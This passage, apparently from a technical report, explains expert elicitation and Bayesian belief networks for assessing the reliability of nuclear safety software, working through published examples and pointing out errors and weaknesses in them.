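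The analyst multiplies each expert's scores to get the expert's weight, but gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions that matter. Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges instead is a mistake, because it can give a range that no expert believes. If one expert says 1 to 2 and another says 9 to 10, the result is 5 to 6. Colson and Cooke report that this method failed a standard test of statistical accuracy in 18 of 33 studies.

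Those 33 studies, from 2006 to March 2015, used panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. This is probably the best evidence about working experts in general, because organisations commissioned the studies for real decisions.

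The weighted average beat a plain average in 32 of the 33 studies, but on the same questions that had set the weights. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and scored the result on the rest, over every possible split. The weighted average then won in 26 of the 33. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen about once in 1,000 times. (In an earlier test by another researcher, Clemen, weighting won in 9 of 14 older studies, which could easily be chance.)

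Weighting gives narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the weighted answers were about twice as informative as the plain average, but their statistical accuracy was only about 75% as high. That may be a good trade for a cost estimate, but a safety assessor, who mainly needs the range to include the bad outcomes, might prefer the plain average.

Colson and Cooke also concede that a true test is rarely possible, because analysts ask experts about things that nobody can observe. The difficulty is worse for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, because the calibration questions will mostly concern more common events. Strigini treats success on easier predictions as necessary for trusting an expert on harder ones. On that view, a good score is a much weaker reason to believe an expert than a bad score is to discount one.

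### Group sessions and reasons against

Weighting experts' answers can't remove a mistake that every expert shares. If the whole panel overlooks the same branch of a fault tree, any average of their answers will omit it too. Strigini therefore sides with Kaplan, quoting his advice to "Weigh evidence, not experts!", and with other researchers who want experts to criticise each other's reasoning instead of merely pooling their conclusions.

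Strigini's recommendations form a procedure for such a session. An analyst first defines the question exactly, including the operating conditions, because experts asked for "the failure rate" may each assume different conditions. The experts get some training in probability. Each expert then sets out the evidence they know and the steps in their reasoning, and the others look for omissions and errors. A statistician, who needn't know the plant, turns the agreed evidence into a probability. If the group doesn't reach a consensus, it should at least know which step it disagrees about and how much the disagreement matters.

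American nuclear safety studies have used such sessions, and a 1991 paper by Keeney and von Winterfeldt reported favourably on the training. But Strigini cites no measurement of whether the discussion made the estimates more accurate, and warns that groups can come to agree without good reason. The sessions are also expensive because specialists must run them.

An easier defence against overconfidence is to ask experts why they might be wrong, which Strigini calls partially effective. A general warning seems to help less. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) told participants to avoid the biases in their estimates of causes of death, but the participants couldn't correct for them. Strigini suspects that asking experts to justify a conclusion may even backfire, because they will reread the evidence with the conclusion in mind, but found no experiment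 that tested this. Strigini suggests instead breaking the argument into steps and having the expert consider each one separately.

### Replacing the expert with a rule

People also judge the same evidence differently on different occasions, and this inconsistency alone makes their judgements less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Goldberg (1970), in which 29 clinicians used the results of a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The study used data from 861 patients who had been diagnosed independently. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they always gave the same answer for the same evidence.

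Goldberg could check the formulas against independent diagnoses, but nobody can check a formula for very rare software failures that way. Strigini warns that imitating an expert whose skill is unproven may copy the expert's mistakes, and would rather model how the expert ought to reason, with every premise and inference written out. When such a model and the expert disagree, people can look for an error in the model's logic or dispute one of its premises. If they find nothing wrong with either, they should conclude that the expert is mistaken.

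## Writing the safety argument as a probability model

Delic and colleagues proposed using belief networks to model the reasoning behind an expert's verdict, so that the verdict can be compared with the model. They argued that most engineering judgement must be statistical, consciously or not, because the expert predicts how one system will behave from experience of similar systems. If they are right, the rules of probability are a reasonable standard for checking such judgement.

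A belief network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity, arrows joining some of the nodes, and a probability table for each node. People supply the diagram and the tables, and a computer works out what they imply, including how each new observation should change the other probabilities.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

Neil, Littlewood and Fenton introduce the method in *Applying Bayesian Belief Networks to System Dependability Assessment* with the example of a colleague who is late for work. The colleague may have overslept, or the London Underground may have failed. The network has a node for each cause, a node for being late, and an arrow from each cause to the lateness node. A node with no incoming arrows needs only one probability, which in this example is 5% for oversleeping and 30% for an Underground failure. Any other node needs probabilities for every combination of values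 of the nodes that point to it.

| Overslept | Underground failed | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 60% |
| No | No | 10% |

Averaged over the four cases, the chance that the colleague is late is 27.55%. If the Underground has failed, the chance is 61.5%. To reason back from the lateness to the Underground, the computer uses Bayes' theorem:

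P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true. If A is an Underground failure and B is the colleague being late, P(A | B) is 0.615 × 0.30 / 0.2755, or 67%, up from 30% before we knew the colleague was late.

If the colleague then phones to say they overslept, the probability of an Underground failure, calculated from the same tables, falls back to 36%. Oversleeping explains the lateness, so the lateness is no longer much evidence about the trains. An assessor needs the same reasoning when a test fails and the cause could be the software or the test rig. Evidence that the rig was faulty should restore much of the lost confidence in the software.

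Delic and colleagues' example of a software inspection needs only two nodes, one for whether the module has the bug and one for whether the inspection raises an alarm. By Bayes' theorem, an alarm raises the probability of a bug from 3% to 73%, and no alarm lowers it to 0.4%. The prior matters as much as the quality of the inspection. If only 0.3% of modules had the bug, the same alarm would be right only 21% of the time.

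The arrow in this network runs from the bug to the alarm, although the inspector reasons from the alarm to the bug. Delic and colleagues regard this as an advantage. People tend to treat evidence that points from an effect to its cause as weaker than evidence that points from a cause to its effect, even when the two are mathematically equivalent. With a network, they can state the relationship in whichever direction they understand best, and the computer can work out the reverse.

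### What a missing arrow asserts

Delic and colleagues' next example concerns software with an unknown probability of failure on demand. One node represents that probability, and arrows run from it to three other nodes, which record whether any failure occurs in separate runs of 500, 2,500 and 5,000 tests. No arrows join the three test nodes.

Those gaps mean that once somebody knows the software's failure probability, they can learn nothing more about one run's result from another's. Statisticians call this conditional independence. For someone who is still uncertain about the software, the runs are related. If every failure probability in the example is equally likely at first, a failure in the 500-test run raises the chance of a failure in the 5,000-test run from 41% to 97%, because it changes the belief about the software. The diagram shows this as a path through the top node.

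The claim can be false, for example if a log file slowly fills the shutdown computer's disk. The chance of a failure then depends on how many tests came before, and the network needs another node or arrow. A network with an arrow between every pair of nodes would avoid such mistakes, because its tables could represent any relationship. But its diagram would no longer show which facts are irrelevant to which others, and people would have to supply many more probabilities. Delic and colleagues found choosing nodes and arrows fairly easy compared with filling in tables, but they warned that a diagram's exact implications can be hard to grasp. A critic should therefore examine missing arrows as closely as the arrows that are drawn.

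### Five thousand tests without a failure

To keep the testing example simple, Delic and colleagues allowed the failure probability only six values, from zero (software with no faults) to 1 in 100. They first gave each value the same prior. If the failure probability is p, the chance of passing all 5,000 tests is (1 − p)^5,000. Multiplying each prior by this chance and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives the posterior after those tests.

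| Probability of failure on demand | Prior | Chance of passing 5,000 tests | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 100% | 28.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 16.7% | 99.5% | 28.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.7% | 95.1% | 26.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16.7% | 60.7% | 17.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 16.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In the caption to their chart of this result, Delic and colleagues wrote that the model gives the "majority" of the probability to fault-free software. It gives 28%, barely more than the share for software that fails once in a million demands. Anyone with the priors and the formula can find this mistake with a pocket calculator. If an expert had only asserted that the software was probably free of faults, readers could not have checked the claim by recalculating it.

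In a sounder remark in the same caption, Delic and colleagues suspected that the high figure for fault-free software came from their choice of 1 in a million as the lowest failure probability above zero. Adding three smaller values (down to 1 in a billion) and again giving every value the same prior cuts the posterior for fault-free software to 15%, even though the tests are the same.

### Which conclusions survive a different prior

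Delic and colleagues also listed three other priors that an expert might hold. They used these priors to show what each implies about test results before any testing, but the same numbers also give the posteriors after a clean run. The names in the table below describe the four priors.

| Prior | Fault-free, before and after 5,000 clean tests | 1 in 10,000 or worse, before and after | 1 in 1,000 or worse, before and after |
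|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 17% → 28% | 50% → 17% | 33% → 0.19% |
| Sceptical | 1% → 2% | 69% → 45% | 29% → 0.23% |
| Hopeful | 70% → 80% | 15% → 3% | 10% → 0.04% |
| Moderate | 30% → 36% | 25% → 11% | 10% → 0.07% |

People with these four priors would still give probabilities from 2% to 80% that the software is free of faults, but they would all be almost certain that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Software that fails once in a million demands passes 5,000 tests almost as reliably as perfect software, so passing them hardly helps to distinguish the two. Software that fails once in 1,000 demands would pass all 5,000 less than 1% of the time.

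The claim that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands falls in between. The sceptic would be 55% confident in it and the hopeful expert 97%. This fits the failure-free testing rule, under which 5,000 tests are enough for a bound of 1 in 1,000 but far too few for one of 1 in 10,000. An assessor can try several priors in this way to check whether a conclusion depends on somebody's opinion.

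People who start with different priors may still disagree after the same 5,000 tests. Someone who began 95% sure that the software failed on 1 in 1,000 demands, and gave the other 5% to 1 in 10,000, would still have 17% doubt about the bound of 1 in 1,000. Delic and colleagues ask evaluators to vary the prior within a plausible range, so people have to argue about whether this pessimistic prior is plausible. That argument is about evidence such as the developer's earlier projects, and other engineers can join it.

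All four priors also give zero probability to any failure probability above 1 in 100, and no evidence can raise a prior of zero. Even if the software failed on every second demand, the network's estimate could not exceed 1 in 100. Delic and colleagues call ruling out values in this way a strong assumption, to be made only with good reasons or after checking that it does not affect the conclusion.

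A network can also expose a contradiction in one person's beliefs. The sceptical prior implies a 54% chance that the software will pass 5,000 tests, and the hopeful prior implies 88%. An expert who chooses the hopeful prior, but would only accept an even bet on the software passing them all, has to change one of those opinions. An interviewer can instead ask how likely various test results are and work back to the prior that the expert seems to hold.

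How much a good prior helps depends on the claim. Strigini and Fenton compare two invented development processes against a requirement of at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Software from the mediocre process has a 21% risk of missing the requirement, which falls to 5% after 10,000 tests without a failure. Software from the improved process starts at 5% and falls to 1% after the same tests. In this example, knowing that the developers used the improved process reduces the risk as much as 10,000 successful tests do.

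Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1998), in *Assessing Dependability of Safety Critical Systems using Diverse Evidence*, summarise a Bayesian analysis in which a developer's record with earlier products improved confidence in a new one only modestly, unless the assessor started with extremely strong beliefs. Writing the argument as a Bayesian network can't remove this difficulty, but it shows any strong starting belief that the argument relies on.

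### A safety case with a development history

Delic and colleagues then built a larger network for a fictional organisation, which they describe as "built, like a novel character, out of realistic fragments". Its safety case combines evidence from testing the finished product with evidence about how the developers worked.

The network starts with the number of faults in the first complete version of the software. Subtracting the faults found in debugging gives the number left at delivery. Each remaining fault has a size, which is the chance that a demand will trigger it. The sizes are powers of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The software's probability of failure on demand is the sum of its faults' sizes, assuming that no demand triggers two of them. This probability determines the chance of failures in acceptance testing and in service.

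Several plausible influences have no nodes in the model. The skill of the team and the difficulty of the problem surely affect the number of faults, but Delic and colleagues had no data for a table of how much. They assumed that the organisation had built many similar products by the same process, and used the record of those products to account for all such influences. They took the actual figures from programs in academic experiments. They also assumed that the sizes of the faults found in debugging are no evidence of the sizes of those left behind. Someone who thinks that a project with large early faults probably has large later ones would want an extra arrow in the model.

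They assumed 50,000 simulated demands in acceptance testing and 500 real demands over the software's lifetime.

| | Before acceptance testing | After 50,000 tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected probability of failure on demand | 2 in 10,000 | 8 in 10 million |
| Chance that it is 1 in 1,000 or worse | 12% | almost 0 |
| Chance of at least one failure in service | 6% | 0.04% |

Before the tests, there is also a 28% chance that the software will fail them. Delic and colleagues point out that this makes the project much riskier for the developer than for the regulator, since software that fails its acceptance test won't go into service. If the software passes, it very probably meets a requirement of 1 in 1,000.

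They concluded that the testing was much stronger evidence than the development process. That is true of the change from the first column to the second, but the process evidence still contributes a lot to the final figure. Strigini and Fenton's rule of thumb is that, without any process evidence, the expected failure probability after N clean tests is around 1/N. For 50,000 tests that is 2 in 100,000, about 25 times higher than the network's answer. The rest of the improvement comes from the prior. Since the software had a 72% chance of passing 50,000 tests before anyone ran them, the prior must already have put more than 70% of its weight on failure probabilities below 1 in 10,000. An assessor who doubts that programs from academic experiments resemble the plant's software should therefore doubt the factor of 25, but can still accept the 2 in 100,000 that rests on the tests alone.

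### Sixteen faults

Delic and colleagues report a flaw in their larger network. They described the number of faults before debugging with a curve that fitted their sample but allowed at most 16 faults. If the developers found and fixed 16, the network would imply that the software was now perfect. Most engineers would conclude instead that such a bad program probably still had more faults.

Delic and colleagues accepted the approximation because no program in their sample had more than 8 faults. They reasoned that if debugging found more than 8, the organisation would stop the evaluation and rework the software. This rule avoids the absurd conclusion at 16 faults but leaves a related problem below 8.

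Their curve (a binomial distribution) treats the program as 16 places that might each contain a fault, independently and with the same probability q. Debugging finds each fault with probability d. If it finds k faults, 16 − k places remain, and the expected number of faults still in them is

(16 − k) × q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Only the first factor depends on what the developers found, so each fault they find lowers the expected number left by the same amount. After they fix 8 faults, the network's expected number of remaining faults is half what it would be if they had found none.

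This could be right for an organisation whose programs all start with about the same number of faults, because finding more of them means that debugging went well. Where some programs are much worse than others, finding many faults suggests that many remain. Which view is right depends on the shape of the curve. With a Poisson distribution, a common curve for counts that has no upper limit, the number found would give no information about the number left. With a more spread-out curve, finding more faults would raise the number expected to remain.

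Delic and colleagues knew that the result depended on how the two distributions interacted, and planned to try other curves. In their worked case the effect was small. When the developers found two faults, about as many as expected, and the software then passed its tests, the expected failure probability was only about 5% lower than without the debugging result. But the problem is in the table, so a reader who looked only at the diagram, where an arrow runs sensibly from initial faults to faults found, could not notice it.

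The debugging table also describes the organisation's usual process, because it comes from projects that had the normal amount of debugging. If managers see a poor prediction and order extra debugging, they can't get a valid answer by entering the additional faults found into the network.

### Proof and criticism

Delic and colleagues distinguished two uses for a network like this. One is to prove a safety claim. The network must then contain every relevant part of the argument, and other people must accept its tables. The researchers thought this would usually be very difficult for claims of very rare failure. For example, a table might have to state exactly how the development team's experience affects the share of failures that are dangerous, and nobody has the data for that.

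Where a complete network is possible, assessors can use it to judge the claim, and can remove a piece of evidence to see whether the claim depends on it. They can also update the network as the project proceeds. At the feasibility stage, they have only the record of past products. Later, they can replace predictions with observations from fault counts, test results and the first years of service.

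A network can also serve as a basis for criticism, even if some of its probabilities are invented. Delic and colleagues used one this way when they worked back from the expert's verdict to a set of beliefs that would support it. They considered criticism as important as proof, because a proof about a real system is complete only if people accept its premises. They noted that in the physical sciences a mathematical argument doesn't establish a theory by itself, and researchers still have to look for observations that contradict it. The two uses differ in how uncertain the premises are, and a network built for criticism can move towards proof as people collect data.

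Their own examples are much more useful as criticism. The larger network shows how much of the final figure comes from testing, and because its assumptions are stated, a reader can find the problem with the fault count. It proves nothing about any real plant, since both the organisation and its record are fictional.

Neil and colleagues wanted everyone involved in a decision to build their own network, because they didn't think there was a single correct argument for a system's dependability. A developer and an assessor who disagreed could then compare their diagrams and tables until they found the source of the disagreement. Neil and colleagues acknowledged that this would not guarantee safer systems, only more accountability and a freer exchange of experience.

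### Filling in the tables

People must supply many more probabilities as the number of arrows grows. In a simple example network from Fenton and colleagues, reliability depends on the number of faults and the amount of use. Each of the three can be low, medium or high, so the reliability table needs 27 entries. With two more influences of the same kind, it would need 243. Few of these probabilities will be based on data.

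The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored a much larger network for software that protects nuclear reactors. In *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2018) built it from three rounds of questions to experts and used published data to refine some of the tables. The network estimates how many defects enter the software and how many the developers remove in each of five development phases. It then converts the number of remaining defects into a probability of failure on demand.

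The team tried the model on a control system at an American test reactor and on a prototype protection system from Korea. The mean failure probabilities were about 6 and 9.5 in 10,000. The medians were at least 50 times lower, because a small chance that the software is very unreliable raises the mean. For the American system, the median would satisfy a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the mean would not, so a safety case's conclusion can depend on which one it uses. The NRC report calls it "inappropriate" to use the results for regulatory decisions, because the team had limited data and incomplete knowledge of both systems. For example, they had to estimate the size of the Korean program from its lines of code, and the plausible sizes implied between about 7 and 30 remaining defects.

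The report gives the American system's failure probability a standard deviation of about 1.8 in 100,000, which puts the printed mean and median about 33 standard deviations apart. In any distribution, the mean and median are at most one standard deviation apart, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong.

Idaho National Laboratory's BAHAMAS tool relies on a network instead of test data and traces software failures back to human errors during development. This could be useful before there is a system to test. But in Delic and colleagues' larger example, testing lowered the expected failure probability by a factor of about 250, and without it the estimate would have depended entirely on the prior.

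Some methods reduce the work by assuming a standard pattern for how claims combine. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates the effort for one such method, by Hobbs and Lloyd. The user chooses one weight for each supporting claim and two other settings for each step in the argument. A claim with ten supporting claims then needs 12 decisions, whereas a full table would have 1,024 rows.

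For an argument with about 350 nodes, a typical size among published cases, Diemert and Weber calculated that users would make 971 decisions if they set everything by hand, or 480 with sensible defaults. They estimated that the 480 decisions would take about 14 hours. They assumed five minutes to judge each item of evidence, which accounts for around 11 of those hours, and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. None of these times were measured, and 30 seconds seems very short for the kind of probability that Delic and colleagues found hardest to justify. Practitioners in a survey that Diemert and Weber cite named the extra effort as a main barrier to using such methods.

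### Warnings from people who built networks

Delic and colleagues concluded that their method was useful but easy to misuse. A network for a safety case is in effect a complicated computer program shown as an attractive picture, and the picture tempts people to skip the details. The researchers also expected people to be strongly tempted to stop at the first network that seemed to support the desired claim. They therefore wanted readers to treat a network as a way to make the argument visible, not as irrefutable evidence.

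In 2004, after several projects with networks, Strigini reported that small ones had helped to clarify and correct arguments about probability, but larger ones had caused problems. A diagram that looks easy to understand can mislead its builders about its mathematical meaning, and people tended to build models too complex for them to check, or often even to understand. Splitting a large model into manageable parts can add unintended assumptions. Strigini also warned that a number can affect a decision even when the people deciding know it is untrustworthy.

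As a partial remedy, Strigini's colleagues were working on ways to show experts the consequences of their own model from several angles, so that they could spot any they didn't believe. The table of priors and expected test results does this on a small scale. Strigini doubted that better tools would help with people unwilling to listen to the warnings.

### For and against Bayesian probability

The case for using Bayesian probability starts from the assessor's task, which is to decide whether a particular system meets its requirement. Many engineers prefer to use probability only for events they can repeat and count, but Neil and colleagues argue that even the standard example of a coin involves judgement. Someone who gives heads a probability of one half must first believe that this coin is fair, and nobody checks that by testing a large sample of coins from the bank. The Bayesian approach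 still uses good frequencies where they exist, because a rational person's degree of belief should match them.

Stating a forecast in numbers also makes it possible to find out that it was wrong. Neil and colleagues give the example of a forecast that a system is "on the whole fairly risk-free" in most situations. No record of accidents could contradict this forecast, so nobody could learn from its failure. Vague forecasts are also hard to weigh against the cost of a delay, which managers usually express in figures.

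Fenton and colleagues compared Bayesian probability with several other ways of calculating with uncertainty before choosing it. None was perfect for their purpose, but they judged Bayesian probability the most mature, and it comes with a theory of how to make decisions under uncertainty. They were particularly concerned that a rival method, Dempster-Shafer theory, could not represent dependence between pieces of evidence, which could make an assessment too optimistic.

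However, Bayesian methods require people to express what they know in an unfamiliar form. Delic and colleagues admitted that this might be prohibitively difficult and that only experiments could settle whether it was. It isn't even clear how to express knowing nothing, because priors that look neutral can lead to different conclusions. One such prior gives equal weight to six possible failure probabilities, none worse than 1 in 100. Another treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which puts 99% of the weight on values worse than 1 in 100. After 5,000 clean tests, the chance that the software is free of faults is 28% under the first prior and zero under the second. The doubts about the bound of 1 in 1,000 are again similar, at 0.2% and 0.7%.

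Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. The sceptical and the hopeful expert both follow the rules of probability, but at most one of them can be close to the truth about fault-free software. Fenton and colleagues found that assessors at Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships and industrial systems, could explain their reasoning better with networks, and that building the networks led to improvements in the safety case. This is evidence that the method helps people communicate, but Fenton and colleagues accept that only operational testing can validate the predictions. Such testing would take far too long for the rarest failures.

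The most practical objection is that an assessor may be unable to state a complete prior distribution. They might be 90% sure that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, but have no idea how to spread the remaining 10% over larger values or the 90% over smaller ones. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* treats asking for a complete distribution as impractical. It relies instead on the few beliefs that the assessor can state precisely, and looks for conclusions that err on the side of caution about everything else.

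## A nuclear assessor's judgement turned into a model

Delic and colleagues invented the organisation in their larger network. Researchers at City University in London, including Strigini, then tried to model how a real assessor reasons, working with Pierre-Jacques Courtois, a nuclear assessor at AV Nuclear in Brussels. *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1997) describes the first version of the model.

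The model is for computer systems in the highest safety category at nuclear plants, such as those that shut down a reactor. It covers only the first step of development. The plant's operator (the licensee) starts with a requirements document, mostly in ordinary language, that describes what the system must do. The computer system specification then divides the safety functions between hardware and software and describes how the system will detect its own failures. The assessor must decide whether this specification is adequate for safety.

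The network has five possible ratings for a specification. An "awful" specification clearly has real problems. An "unsatisfactory" one seems to have problems, but they are hard to pin down. "OK" means the assessor is fairly sure there are none, although the document doesn't make this obvious. "Good" and "wonderful" specifications have no safety problems, and their presentation makes this clear, more so for "wonderful" ones.

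### What the assessor could observe

The network has 28 nodes in three parts, and the assessor can normally observe 15 of them.

One part of the model covers the requirements document. The assessor can't directly observe the document's quality, or whether it identifies the important hazards, but can read other people's reports on it, such as the plant experts' safety assessment. Fenton and colleagues compare the quality node to general intelligence, which people infer from how someone does at several kinds of task.

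Another part of the network covers the design process, whose performance depends on the quality of the requirements, the designers' competence, the complexity of the problem, the resources available and the benefit of following design guidelines. Most of the evidence is indirect. To judge competence, for example, the assessor counts how many similar systems by the same designers were licensed and have since shown no safety defects. The manufacturer reports how many resources it used, but may exaggerate, so the network also has a node for commercial pressure.

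The last part covers how the licensee, the manufacturer and the regulator check the specification itself. The assessor sees the manufacturer's checks only through its reports, which nearly always look reasonably good. The licensee's checks therefore count for more at this stage.

"Observe" has a broad meaning here, because the assessor has to judge whether the designers' reputation is "good" or "doubtful" and whether commercial pressure is "high" or "low". The network therefore still relies on judgement, but on many small judgements that other people can question separately and the computer combines.

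### Drawing out the probabilities

For small probability tables, the assessor wrote down the numbers directly. For many nodes, they counted how often each result had followed each set of conditions in safety cases they had worked on before. They then corrected the counts for the small sample and for anything unusual about those cases. Sometimes the counts suggested a general rule that the assessor had never put into words. Fenton and colleagues wanted a thorough second check of these tables, because the procedure is open to the biases that psychologists have documented.

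The assessor gave figures for the number of valid issues that the licensee's check leaves unresolved, but only for awful, OK and wonderful specifications. The researchers saved some work by interpolating between these, placing "unsatisfactory" 15% of the way from awful to OK and "good" 85% of the way from OK to wonderful. The table shows the resulting chance that the check leaves no valid issues unresolved.

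| Quality of the licensee's check | Awful | Unsatisfactory | OK | Good | Wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 22% | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| OK | 5% | 7% | 15% | 79% | 90% |
| High | 2% | 2% | 5% | 69% | 80% |

If the specification is merely OK, a good check will almost always find a few issues and will report none only 5% of the time, while a poor check will report none 90% of the time. A report of no issues is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how carefully the licensee looked. Many assessors probably know this already, but writing down the numbers lets a colleague question whether 5% is too low.

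The work moved back and forth between nodes, arrows and tables. Filling in a table often showed that an earlier choice had been wrong, and the assessor was learning the method at the same time.

### A table with 324 entries

The node for the performance of the design process has five parents (nodes whose arrows point to it). Three parents have three states each and two have two, which makes 108 combinations. The node itself has three states, so its table needs 324 entries. The three entries for each combination must add up to 100%, so only 216 of them are independent. The 1997 report appeared before anyone had filled in this table to the assessor's satisfaction.

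One remedy is to add a node that combines several parents. Idaho National Laboratory's *BAHAMAS Calculation*, a guide to its software reliability tool, calls this "divorcing". For example, a three-state node for the team's capability could combine competence, resources and guidelines. The two smaller tables would need 78 independent numbers in total. But the assessor kept all five parents because they thought that resources matter more when the problem is complex, and this would be harder to express if the main table no longer showed resources separately.

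Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues explain how they completed the table in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (1998). The assessor ranked the parents by influence, with the quality of the requirements first, then competence, complexity, resources and guidelines. They fixed resources and guidelines at their best values and filled in the 27 combinations of the other three parents by hand, which took 54 independent numbers.

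For the two weakest parents, resources and guidelines, the assessor stated rules in words, which the researchers turned into a formula. If resources are inadequate, the chances of "OK" and "good" performance both shrink by a fraction k, and the chance of "unsatisfactory" performance rises by the total lost. For average designers with a complex problem, k is 0.4. If the chances with adequate resources were 20% unsatisfactory, 50% OK and 30% good, then with inadequate resources they would be 52%, 30% and 18%. Guidelines work the same way with a smaller fraction. Together, the 54 numbers and nine nonzero fractions replaced the 216.

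The researchers admitted that the formula was somewhat arbitrary, since there are many ways to make a set of probabilities more pessimistic. But critics can discuss a handful of rules much more easily than 216 numbers. Under one rule, resources make no difference if the designers' past competence is low, and another assessor might well disagree. A second rule gives resources more influence than guidelines, yet for average designers with a simple problem both fractions are 0.1.

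An assessor can also check whether a doubtful fraction matters. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' worked cases, the fraction for good designers with a moderately complex problem is 0.2. By their formulas, doubling it would raise the chance of an unsatisfactory design process only from 28% to 29%.

The zeros in the tables distorted the results much more. In the same case, after only two superficial and two average reports on the requirements document, the network gave a probability of 1 that the requirements were poor. Littlewood and colleagues attribute this to zero probabilities in the first versions of several tables. As with a prior of zero, no later evidence can then change the result, and few assessors would claim to be certain after reading four reports.

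### Bad news that makes "awful" less likely

The 1997 report gives some sample results. Because the large table was unfinished, the researchers fixed the values of four of its five parents, assuming average designers, a moderately complex problem, adequate resources and useful guidelines.

| Evidence | Awful | Unsatisfactory | OK | Good | Wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the assumptions | 7.1% | 28.6% | 50.8% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
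| Manufacturer's checks look good | 7.3% | 17.9% | 57.5% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| Manufacturer's checks look unsatisfactory | 4.4% | 57.1% | 33.8% | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| Same, with fairly favourable reports on the requirements | 3.7% | 53.8% | 37.6% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Same again, with good designers and a simple problem | 2.7% | 36.3% | 35.1% | 22.9% | 3.1% |

Most of these results are unsurprising. When the manufacturer's checks look unsatisfactory, the chance that the specification is awful or unsatisfactory rises from 36% to 61%. Favourable reports on the requirements barely make up for this increase. Better designers and an easier problem help much more, although Fenton and colleagues warn that this effect is exaggerated because they assumed the designers were good, whereas a real assessor would have to infer this from reputation and past projects.

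The "awful" column looks wrong. The probability that the specification is awful falls from 7.1% to 4.4% after an unsatisfactory finding, and rises slightly after a good one. By Bayes' theorem, an unsatisfactory finding must be about three times as likely in the tables for an unsatisfactory specification as for an awful one.

A remark in both reports may explain this. The five states combine two questions, whether the specification has safety problems and how clearly it is presented, so they don't form a single scale from worst to best. An awful specification has obvious problems, while an unsatisfactory one has problems that are hard to diagnose. A manufacturer may check a document well when its faults are obvious but badly when the document is obscure. If so, poor checks would be stronger evidence of an "unsatisfactory" specification than of an "awful" one.

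That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the table for the licensee's check. The researchers got that table's figures for "unsatisfactory" by interpolating between "awful" and "OK", which makes sense only if the three states lie on one scale. So the same five words seem to form a scale in one part of the network but not in another. Separate nodes for safety problems and for clarity would have removed the ambiguity, but would have required more tables.

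The oddity seems to have survived into the completed network. Littlewood and colleagues plotted its results for 15 sets of observations, arranged roughly from least to most favourable. The second set differs from the first mainly in that the manufacturer's checks look good instead of unsatisfactory, yet the chance of "awful" rises from 15% to 46%. They wrote that the irregularity at that end of the graph would prompt an expert to re-examine the tables. The expert might find a mistake or decide that the tables were right and had an implication nobody had noticed, but they don't say in the 1998 report which it was.

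An assessor using the network to check whether the specification has problems should add the probabilities of "awful" and "unsatisfactory", because someone who watched only the worst category would mistake bad news for good news.

### What one assessor's model can't settle

Littlewood and colleagues called their network a "first, unvalidated version" and distinguished several kinds of error that validation could check for. The network might misrepresent the assessor's beliefs. Even if it represents them correctly, the assessor might abandon some after seeing what they imply. The beliefs the assessor keeps might still be false. The researchers worked on ways to find the first two kinds of error, such as graphs and formulas that show an expert what a table in the network implies. They did not compare the beliefs with real outcomes.

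Such a comparison would have been difficult anyway. The network's final output is a word such as "OK", not a failure rate, and it concerns a document written long before the system runs. Predicting failures would have required modelling the later phases too, which the researchers judged impractical in the time they had.

The numbers also represent essentially one assessor's experience, with systems whose identities were kept from even the co-authors. The researchers thought several experts would be unlikely to agree on such detailed tables, because so much of the subject matter was "soft". Even a single expert's beliefs might be less precise than the numbers. Someone who writes 0.15 because the table needs an entry might have been equally happy with 0.1 or 0.25.

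They suggested settling for coarser beliefs in such cases. For example, experts might all agree that better designers make a good specification more likely, without agreeing on how much more likely. An analyst could then look for the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that shared belief.

Littlewood and colleagues also worried about tunnel vision. Experts leave a kind of evidence out of a network if it is usually unavailable or unimportant. If that evidence later turns up and matters, they may overlook it because the network does not include it.

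The researchers do report one benefit, which is that building the network helped the expert question their own criteria. The claim is believable, given how many questions the tables raise, but it comes from people who built the model.

### Three practical problems

This project was one of those that led Strigini to warn in 2004 about misleading diagrams, overcomplicated models and untrustworthy numbers. Strigini did not expect better mathematics to solve these problems.

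Readers will misread the results of the Courtois model if they treat the five states of the specification as marks out of five, which they resemble.

Fenton and colleagues had already warned in 1997 that if the assessor has to revise the tables again after every new graph, the network was too complex from the start. In that case, they wrote, the notation has led the assessor to add more detail than anyone can manage.

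Strigini expects people to anchor on even a weakly supported figure and revise it too slowly when experience contradicts it. The figure can also become a reference point in the negotiations around a safety case. Managers may be more confident in it than the technical experts who produced it, because the experts remember how they got it.

### Seven experts and two reactor systems

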